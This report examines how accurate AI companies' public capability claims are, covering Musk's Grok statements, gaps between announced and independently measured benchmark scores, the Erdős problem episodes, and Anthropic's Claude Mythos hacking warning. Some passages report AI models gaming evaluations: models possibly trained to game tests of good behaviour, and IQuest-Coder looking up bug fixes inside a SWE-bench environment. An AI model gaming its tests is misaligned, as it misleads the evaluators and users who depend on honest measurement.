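# Unverified Capability Claims by AI Executives: Accuracy, Effects on the AI Race, and Disclosure Rules

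## What is an unverified capability claim, and who is listening?

A capability claim is a public statement about what an AI system can do, will do by some date, or does better than rival systems. It is unverified if nobody independent of the company can check it when it is made. Some unverified claims later prove accurate, and a few prove too modest, but people often have to act on them before anyone knows how accurate they are.

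Elon Musk made two such claims on 10 November 2026. Musk runs xAI, which builds the Grok AI models and is now part of his rocket company SpaceX. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026), he wrote on his social network X that Grok 4.8, which xAI had not yet released, was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, a model from its rival Anthropic. He also predicted that the next major version, Grok 5, would surpass Opus 5.5 within two or three months.

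No outsider could test either statement that day, but listeners had more reason to believe the remark about Grok 4.8. It was what lawyers call a statement against interest, because it flattered a competitor and could only make Musk's next product look worse. People seldom invent facts that hurt them, which gives a listener some reason to believe the remark. But Musk could still benefit from it, since a concession also lowers expectations and may make the boast beside it sound more candid. The remark about Grok 5 served Musk's interest, so listeners had no such reason to believe it.

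The two statements also differ in when they could be checked. Grok 4.8 probably existed in November. Musk had said in mid-September that it would finish training that week, according to *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家). Staff at xAI could therefore have compared it with Opus 5.5, and Musk could have known the result. Nobody could yet know whether the forecast about Grok 5 was right, because its deadline falls between mid-January and mid-February 2027. A listener can still check the forecaster's record. In August 2025 Musk promised that Grok 5 would "be out before the end of this year", according to GameRevolution's *'ChatGPT 5 vs. Grok 5' Trend Explained Amid Elon Musk's Promise*, but it had not been released fifteen months later.

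### Six kinds of claim

Musk comments on his models before, during and after their release, so his posts include examples of most kinds of capability claim. The simplest kind is a claim to be ahead of rivals. Hours after OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, he posted that "Grok 4 Heavy was smarter 2 weeks ago than GPT5 is now" (Fox Business, *Musk jabs at OpenAI, says Grok 4 Heavy 'smarter 2 weeks ago'*). No test could refute this claim, because "smarter" doesn't specify a task on which to compare the models.

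A benchmark score is more definite. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. On 20 August 2026 Musk shared a post showing that Grok 4.6 had scored 59 on the Agentic Index, tying Claude Opus 5 for first place (24/7 Wall St., *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark*, 2026). The firm Artificial Analysis compiles the index, which covers tool use and long tasks that a model carries out on its own.

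Other claims concern an internal model, which a company uses or tests but has not released. In June 2026, Musk announced that Grok 4.5 had entered private testing at SpaceX and Tesla, both of which he runs. Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla* repeated the report that the model rivaled Anthropic's Claude Opus.

A warning of danger is also a capability claim. When Anthropic warned about the hacking abilities of its model Claude Mythos, it also told the world it had built a very capable model. Warnings and reassurances are unusually hard to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that companies do not make standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. They do report scores on tests of good behavior, but Cotra points out that training may have taught the models to game those tests.

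Forecasts are a fifth kind. In August 2026, Musk predicted that Grok 4.7 would arrive in three to four weeks and "exceed all current models" (Axios, *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks*, 2026). A month later, he said that Grok 4.7 was roughly at the level of Opus 5.0 and that a later version, Grok 4.9, might match Anthropic's Fable. A Fable model was already on the market in August, so Musk's later statement suggests that his forecast was wrong.

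The last kind of claim concerns cost or efficiency. Musk described Grok 4.5 at its July 2026 launch as "an Opus-class model, but faster, more token-efficient and lower cost", in a post that Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted. (A token is a chunk of text, and companies usually charge by the token.) Any customer can check the price and speed on the day of release, but "Opus-class" is a comparison with a rival, and checking it requires a test that both sides would accept.

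### Degrees of verification

Claims also differ in how much the listener has to take on trust. In order, from the most trust to the least:

1. A bare assertion offers only the speaker's word. Musk's statement that Grok 4.7 matched Opus 5.0, and not Opus 5.1, has the precision of a measurement, but he may have been reporting an impression.

2. The company's own score attaches a number to a named test. The listener still does not know how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use or how much computing power the company spent. Researchers call these choices elicitation, and they can change a score considerably. The company also decides which results to publish.

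3. A score with a published method gives critics something to work on, even if they cannot repeat the test. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, examined a risk report in which Anthropic had relied on an internal survey of model use. The reviewers objected to the sample size, the coarseness of the questions and the way Anthropic had framed them, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. They could not have said any of this about a bare percentage.

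4. Testing or review by an outsider with company access can reach evidence that the public never sees. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of its August report and a large amount of other unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. The reader gets a second opinion this way, but cannot repeat the work behind it.

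5. After release, anyone can test the model. This settles what the model scores, though it may not settle which model is better. In August 2026 Grok 4.6 finished ahead of Claude Fable 5 on the Agentic Index, yet just behind Fable 5 Max on the Intelligence Index, which the same firm compiles. The settings differ as well: the tie at 59 compared Grok 4.6 on "high" with Opus 5 on "max".

6. Some results prove themselves. If a model writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a separate program can check every step, and anyone can run that program without trusting the company at all. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the company says it means. The proof also leaves out how many other problems the model failed to solve, how much the attempt cost and how much help the staff gave.

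The scale ranks claims by how much trust they warrant, so even a bare assertion at the bottom may be correct. The kind of claim limits how high it can rank. A forecast stays at the bottom until its date arrives. A claim about an internal model can rarely get past the fourth degree before the model is released, unless the model has produced something that outsiders can check.

### The main evaluators and their access

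METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI agents. METR says it is funded mainly by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it accepts access to their models and substantial free use of them. It evaluates some models before release. METR's *Updates* include a summary, dated 22 September 2026, of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5, so outside evidence already existed for one side of Musk's November comparison. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in risk assessments, but not xAI.

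Epoch AI, a research group, mostly runs released models on a common set of benchmarks, which requires little more than the access any customer can buy. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also helps fund METR, tests models, some before release, under voluntary arrangements with developers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, also relies on voluntary agreements to test unreleased models, but it needs no permission to test models that developers let anyone download.

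"Access" can mean very different things, as METR's work with Anthropic in autumn 2026 shows. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on a single company document. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it did neither. A second METR team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The team saw internal performance data and interviewed about 15 employees, but did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other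 companies' models. Readers cannot easily judge which figure to prefer because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It argued that it could not publish everything itself because some of the information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. That is a reasonable case for using evaluators, but it also means that they depend on the company's continued consent, even if their funding is independent.

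### The gap between internal and released models

Companies use their best models internally before they sell them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, puts the usual interval at weeks or months and notes that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the public announcement. During that interval, outsiders without special access cannot test the model.

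Waiting for the release does not fully solve the problem, because the company keeps training the model. Two versions saved during training, called checkpoints, can have the same name but different abilities. While Grok 4.5 was in private testing, Musk said that further training was steadily improving it. A test of the July product therefore cannot show whether the comparison with Claude Opus was accurate for the June version.

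The few outsiders who see an internal model may not be free to talk about it. METR (2026) restricts information about nonpublic models, including their capabilities and the developer's identity, to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename. Companies probably wouldn't grant access otherwise, but an evaluator who heard an executive exaggerate a model's capabilities might have to keep quiet.

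*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models how this gap affects competitors. Two firms each choose a speed of development between zero and one, while safety advances at a fixed rate *g*. If the leading firm's deployed technology gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. They can race at full speed or pace themselves, moving at speed *g* to stay level with safety. Each firm sees its rival's capability only after a delay *L*, the time between developing a model and deploying it.

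A firm that secretly starts racing thus gains a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival can notice. If safety advances at half the maximum speed and the delay is two months, the lead equals one month of full-speed work. Fudenberg and Koh prove that at intermediate levels of risk, restraint by both firms can last only if the delay is below a critical length. Whatever the delay, restraint cannot last when the risk is low and can last when it is high. The firms in their model never make announcements, so the result does not show whether a rival should believe one. It does explain why a rival would want to know about a competitor's undisclosed capabilities, and might pay attention even to poor evidence.

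### The four audiences

Rival laboratories use claims to decide how fast to move, when to release their own models and how much testing they have time to do first. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were aimed at "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently thinks that rivals use what they learn. Such technical details are more useful to a competitor than a boast on X, but a boast may still affect a competitor's guess about how far behind it is.

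Investors decide what a company is worth and whether to finance its next round of computing. SpaceX had gone public before it released Grok 4.5, so anyone with a brokerage account could trade on Musk's remarks. An X user posted the Agentic Index score, Musk repeated it, and the investment site 24/7 Wall St. put his post on its homepage, adding that corporate buyers now use this benchmark to choose suppliers. The site gave no evidence for that claim, which would matter more to a shareholder than the score itself. US regulators have already penalized companies for overstating their AI to customers or investors, a practice known as AI washing.

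Governments have to decide whether to regulate, what to buy and which threats to prepare for. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow the development of the most advanced AI. An official considering that proposal needs to know how fast the companies are actually progressing, but the companies hold most of the evidence.

The public is the largest audience and the least able to check these claims. ChatGPT had about 700 million users when Musk declared GPT-5 inferior to Grok. These users choose which product to use and how far to rely on its answers. As voters and workers, they also judge how worried to be, often from a headline about a model they cannot yet try.

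## How well do announced capabilities hold up when outsiders test them?

Outsiders who repeat a standard test on a released model usually get a score close to the one the company reported. Large gaps tend to appear when the company tested a different version of the model, let it work for longer, or used a scoring method that its rivals did not. Some accurate claims have also looked false because outsiders ran the model badly.

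### OpenAI's o3

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024, about four months before customers could use it. Chief executive Sam Altman and head of research Mark Chen presented the results, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The company said o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, when most rival models solved about 2%. Epoch AI, which created FrontierMath, tested the released o3 the following April and found that it solved about 10%, as Crouse reported in *OpenAI's o3* (2025).

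The two tests differed in several ways. Epoch AI used 290 problems, while OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may have given the model more computing power or a better harness, the software that controls a model's tools and memory. The model had also changed. Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the released o3 was "more optimized for real-world use cases" and for speed, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*.

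OpenAI's announcement had contained two scores for o3, one of 10% or less and one of at least 25%. Someone from Epoch AI pointed this out in the comments on the essay *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* and added that Epoch did not know how OpenAI had obtained the higher score. Epoch's own result was close to the lower score, but the higher one had made the headlines.

The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation tested both versions of o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that people find easy and AI models find hard. The December preview scored 76% on a limited computing budget and 88% without the limit. The released model scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). OpenAI confirmed that these were different models and that customers would get less computing power than the preview had used. The December scores were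 accurate, but they were for a model that OpenAI never put on sale.

### Meta's Llama 4

Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025. Its announcement, which the blogger Simon Willison reproduced, said that the Maverick model had "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". Visitors to the LMArena website compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and a model's Elo rating rises as it wins votes. The experimental version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*.

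Developers who downloaded Maverick got a different version. When LMArena ranked that version, it placed below older models such as Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AiNews reported.

Meta's claim was literally true because it included the word "experimental," but few readers would have guessed how much that word mattered. LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the model to appeal to human voters, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2025). LMArena also changed its rules and published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, in which the model gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder (2025). Meta replied that it often experimented with different versions. In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said the "results were fudged a little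 bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, The Decoder reported.

### xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4

According to BusinessGhana, critics accused xAI of publishing misleading charts when it launched Grok 3 in February 2025. The charts showed Grok 3 ahead of OpenAI's o3-mini-high on the AIME, a mathematics contest. xAI had included a Grok 3 score based on the most common of 64 answers but showed only a single-answer score for OpenAI's model, which was ahead when both were scored on single answers.

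The main score that xAI reported for Grok 4 in July 2025 held up much better. The company reported 87.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and Epoch AI measured 87%. That August, Musk boasted that Grok 4 Heavy was smarter than GPT-5, which Epoch measured at 84.5% on the same test. These scores don't settle whether he was right, because the difference is within the margin of error and Epoch tested the ordinary Grok 4, not the Heavy version.

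When Epoch AI tested Grok 4 on the 48 private problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, it solved only one, for a score of 2%. But network errors and timeouts interrupted eight problems, most of which Epoch marked as wrong. If Grok 4 had solved all eight, it would have scored 19%. xAI paid for the evaluation, but Epoch published the poor result under an agreement that let it decide what to publish.

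### OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and reported a score of 99.99% on ARC-AGI-3, in which a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize got nearly the same result, 99.9%, but only with a harness that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. With the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves, Astra scored 62.7%. The higher score cost $19,000 and the lower one $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The improvement therefore came from preserving the model's earlier reasoning rather than from a larger budget.

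The claim about Astra's ability therefore held up, but it is less clear what this implies about rivals, which might also improve with a better harness. The developers of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, say that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with their harness, compared with its official score of 30.16%. They ran the test themselves and have a product to promote, so the figure deserves some caution. On the standard harness, Astra was still well ahead of every other released model. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI cited the 99.9% score when it declared that the era of artificial general intelligence had begun. A single benchmark of games cannot support a claim that broad.

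Other numbers in the launch post changed after OpenAI published it. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the page. Astra's reported hallucination rate, a measure of how often it makes things up, fell from 4.2% to 2% within hours and was back at 4.2% by the next evening. The reported score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath Tier 4 dropped from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. Some corrections favored Anthropic, whose models gained about two points each on a medical benchmark.

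OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points from run to run. That is plausible for Tier 4, because the current version has only 41 private problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, and each is worth 2.4 points. Fable's ten-point drop amounts to four problems, and Astra's 97.6% means it missed one. Outsiders can't do the same arithmetic for the hallucination rate. OpenAI built that test itself, and two Stanford researchers told Forlini that its technical report did not give the number of questions.

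### Ten Erdős problems, then one

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogs the hundreds of unsolved problems left by fellow mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and had made progress on 11 others. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems, and it produced no new solutions. Bloom's site had listed the problems as open only because he did not know of those papers. Weil deleted his post.

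Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, had correctly written that the problems were "listed as open", but Weil misreported this as "previously unsolved". Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, understated what the model had done when she wrote that it had simply scraped answers off the internet and passed them off as its own. Finding a forgotten proof in an obscure paper is useful work, and mathematicians have since used AI tools in this way to clear many more problems from Bloom's list.

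On 20 May 2026, seven months later, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns the maximum number of pairs among *n* points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős placed the points on a suitably scaled square grid and obtained about *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) pairs, where *C* is a constant. The term *C*/log log *n* shrinks toward zero as *n* grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. The model proved that, for some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many values of *n*, some arrangement has at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs. Since δ does not shrink, the conjecture is false. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014, according to OpenAI (2026).

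Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, the numbers *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. The model replaced them with a sequence of more complicated number systems. These contain many more elements of absolute value 1, each of which can link many pairs of points one unit apart.

OpenAI presented this result very differently from the one in October. It stated an exact theorem and published the proof, along with an abridged record of the model's reasoning. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also given mathematicians early access, so experts had checked the proof before the public heard about it. Nine of them, including Bloom, wrote a companion paper.

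*Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, is better evidence than an endorsement because they rewrote the argument in a shorter and somewhat more general form, which they could hardly have done without understanding it. They also addressed whether the result was new, the point on which Weil's claim had failed. They traced the main ideas to earlier work in number theory and found that the model's addition was to let the degree of the number systems grow without limit. According to a footnote, the model produced the proof in one attempt, and people then improved the writing using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

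Two teams have since translated the proof into the formal language Lean. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports that one version has 14,831 lines and the other roughly 33,000. Both assume two older theorems without proving them. Lean can be used to verify that a proof is correct, but not to check whether the same proof was published decades ago. Only people who know the literature can judge that, and the question keeps coming up. When OpenAI and the startup Harmonic said in January 2026 that their systems had solved an Erdős problem, some mathematicians replied that the result resembled earlier human work, TechSpot reported.

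OpenAI had tried its model on a collection of Erdős problems, but in the May announcement it still did not say how many the model had failed to solve. Epoch AI has since built a benchmark for which it reports failures as well as successes. The benchmark consists of 68 significant Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026, and Bloom helped select them, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. Each model gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

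### Why announced and measured scores differ

The Llama 4 gap and part of the o3 gap arose because the companies released a different version of the model from the one they had tested. Companies often have ordinary reasons for doing this. For example, the released version may have to be smaller or faster so that customers can afford to use it. The claim becomes misleading when the company lets people assume that the two versions are the same.

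Extra attempts can raise a score even more. Suppose a model solves a problem on 20% of its tries. If the tries are independent, it fails ten in a row with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so it succeeds at least once about 89% of the time. A company could truthfully report either 20% or 89%. The higher figure matters to a customer only if someone can recognize the right answer. A programmer can run ten versions of a program and keep the one that works, but a patient with ten different diagnoses can't tell which is right.

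Real benchmarks mix easy and hard problems, so repeated tries usually help less than this formula implies. OpenAI's o3-mini solved 11% of FrontierMath in Epoch AI's test. If every problem had been equally hard and every try independent, eight tries would have raised that to 61%. The actual figure for eight tries was 20%, according to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. The 11% and 20% scores come from different test conditions, but they suggest that many problems were beyond o3-mini however often it tried. OpenAI also reported 32% from a single try with a programming tool. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, attributed OpenAI's higher results to far more reasoning time than customers could get.

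Companies can also choose the benchmarks on which they look best. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements. A reader often cannot compare two models, because the developers reported different tests.

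Even when models take the same tests, their developers can choose which scores to cite. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Epoch AI's scores for software engineering alone put Fable ahead by 167 to 164, so OpenAI and Anthropic could each have claimed first place. *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (Oh, 2026) argues that a slightly higher average cannot support a claim to lead the field, because people take such a claim to mean that the model is clearly better at most tasks.

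A model may also have seen the test questions during training. OpenAI disclosed that the training data for the o3 preview included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. ARC Prize tested the model on unpublished puzzles, so o3 had probably trained on similar puzzles without seeing the answers to these. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) estimated how much public benchmarks overstate various models' abilities. The overstatement was largest for Alibaba's Qwen and Microsoft's Phi models, at more than 100% by one measure.

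Sometimes a model finds the answers during the test. IQuest-Coder, a Chinese model, drew attention in early 2026 by beating much larger competitors on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. A developer then discovered that the test environment contained each program's later history, including the fixes, and The Decoder reported that the model had looked them up.

When a developer has privileged access to a benchmark, outsiders may suspect that it trained its model on the problems, and that suspicion is hard to settle. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reports that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, owns its 300 original problems and has the solutions to all but 50 of them. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this at the time. This access does not prove that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, but Epoch's test of the released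 model could not rule it out because the test included problems whose solutions OpenAI had.

The remaining mechanism works against the company, because a true claim looks false if an outsider draws out less than a model can do. In July 2026, OpenAI was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score tripled after staff turned on two settings, one that retained the model's reasoning and one that condensed long conversations. Sol completed all six levels of one game with OpenAI's harness, while no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness.

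OpenAI stood to benefit from that result, but Epoch AI has found similar effects in other tests. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Epoch AI also found that the services through which outsiders reach a model often cut off its answers or return errors, especially when the model is new. Early outside tests, which get the most attention, are therefore the most likely to produce scores that are too low.

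A uniform harness still has advantages, because it tests every model under the same conditions and prevents a company from tuning the software to the test. ARC Prize published both of Astra's scores, so readers can see how the model compares with rivals and what it can do with better support.

The test itself may also contain errors. In June 2026 Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the problems in its FrontierMath benchmark, correcting 135 and removing 12. The 25% score that OpenAI announced for o3 and the 10% score that Epoch measured both came from the uncorrected version.

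### How often claims hold up

Nobody appears to have systematically tracked how accurate AI executives' claims turn out to be. Two narrower projects have compared the benchmark scores that developers publish with scores from independent tests.

Epoch AI compared GPQA Diamond results for the best model it had tested from each developer. The table leaves out Mistral, which had not published its own score.

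| Model | Developer's score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |

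None of these gaps is statistically significant, not even the one for Llama 4. Six of the seven developers reported a higher score than Epoch measured, and across all seven the reported scores were 1.1 points higher on average. The standard errors are too large for the comparison to detect a gap of less than about four points for any one model, so it rules out gross exaggeration on this test but not small exaggerations.

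*Close, But How Close?* (Donahue, 2026) compares 194 pairs of scores in which a developer and an independent tester ran the same model on the same benchmark. Developers' scores were 5 points higher on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.5 to 6.6 points. A minority of large gaps raises that average, and many pairs agree closely. For example, the developer of the Chinese model MiMo-V2-Flash reported a score of 83.7% on GPQA Diamond, and Artificial Analysis measured 83.5%. The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers, according to SPAR, the research program that supported the project.

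The five-point gap is not a reliable measure of how much developers exaggerate, because Donahue's method cannot fully separate a developer's generous settings from a tester's poor ones. For example, Epoch AI measured Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 55% on GPQA Diamond when Anthropic had reported 65%, and attributed the difference to settings. Only 15 benchmarks had enough scores from both sides, and an AI model did much of the matching, according to SPAR's *How We Built This*. The comparison also cannot detect training on test questions, which would raise both scores equally.

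Less formal lists are of little use for checking capability claims. Claimer, a website that scores public claims, lists 17 under AI performance, but one of them is about the splashdown of a SpaceX rocket. The site gives the unit distance result a truth score of 55%, based on one piece of evidence.

The famous cases in this section are also a poor guide to how often companies exaggerate. People remember o3 and Llama 4 because the gaps were large. Alibaba's score for Qwen 3 was right to within half a point, but newspapers don't report results like that. Developers announced at least 139 models in 2025, and only a handful led to public disputes. The others can't all be counted as accurate, though, because outsiders never checked most of their scores. Many claims, such as OpenAI's hallucination rate, come from private tests that nobody else can run. Comparisons like Donahue's leave these claims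 out, even though they are where exaggeration is most likely to go unnoticed.

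## Was Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos accurate, or was it marketing?

Most of Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos was accurate. Benchmarks designed by outside researchers support Anthropic's claim that the model was far better than earlier ones at exploiting software flaws. It is less clear how much better the model was at finding flaws, and OpenAI narrowed the gap sooner than Anthropic had predicted. The warning probably also helped Anthropic's business, which is a good reason to check it but not to assume it was false.

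### What Anthropic announced

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to put on general sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described the model as a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws. It said that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at these tasks, and that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

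Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. The participants were to find and repair software flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

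Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, predicted that other companies would release models with similar powers in six to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* compares finding a flaw to noticing a weakness in a padlock's design, and exploiting it to making a pick that opens the lock. An attacker needs both skills, but a model can improve much more at one than at the other.

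### The British tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on exercises in which a model must break into a target system and retrieve hidden text. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

AISI also tested Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

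The simulated network was an easy target in some ways, because nobody was defending it and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Some commentators claimed much more than this. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype*, quotes the columnist Thomas Friedman, who wrote that wide release would let every criminal and country hack any major infrastructure system. AISI's results did not show that, and Anthropic had not claimed it in its announcement.

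### Why GPT-5.5 looked just as good

Within weeks, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the same simulated attack in 2 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 also beat Mythos Preview on a range of the shorter exercises, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*. Skeptics could reasonably question whether Mythos had been exceptional.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped* (2026), a June review of the public evidence, explains why the two models looked so similar. Part of the confusion arose because AISI had first tested an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, while Anthropic gave its partners a stronger one. The reverse happened with o3 and Llama 4, whose customers got the weaker version.

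AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing* later reported that a newer checkpoint completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The checkpoint was also the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The update gives GPT-5.5's result on the first simulation as 3 of 10 instead of 2.

Ten attempts are too few to establish the size of the difference. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as 6 to 3 more than a third of the time. The second simulation adds some evidence that Mythos is better, because GPT-5.5 never completed it.

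The other source of confusion was that many of the tests had become too easy. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is stronger. AISI's set of shorter exercises included six that it expected to take a human expert at least eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and also solved the sixth once AISI removed a limit on how much text it could process.

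Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, including newer and harder ones, into a single index and measured how many months ahead of the trend since early 2025 each model was. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead (90% interval of 3 to 13 months), so its April score was what the trend predicted for November. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

The intervals overlap, so the size of Mythos's lead over GPT-5.5 is uncertain. Some of the scores in the index come from the companies' own reports. Epoch AI nevertheless considered the April version much better than GPT-5.5 at exploiting flaws, the skill most of these benchmarks measure.

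### Exploiting flaws

The clearest evidence comes from two benchmarks that academic researchers released after the announcement. One of them, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and scores how much control the model can gain through each. Mythos Preview reached the highest level, at which an attacker can run any code, on 21 of the 41. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that no other model reached that level under the same conditions. One rival reached it twice with the help of proprietary software.

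ExploitGym covers 898 known flaws in a wider range of programs. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them in the intended way within a two-hour limit, and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. Cheng and colleagues work for Anthropic, which ran its own models on both benchmarks. But Anthropic did not design the tests alone, and ExploitBench's creators checked the company's results and transcripts.

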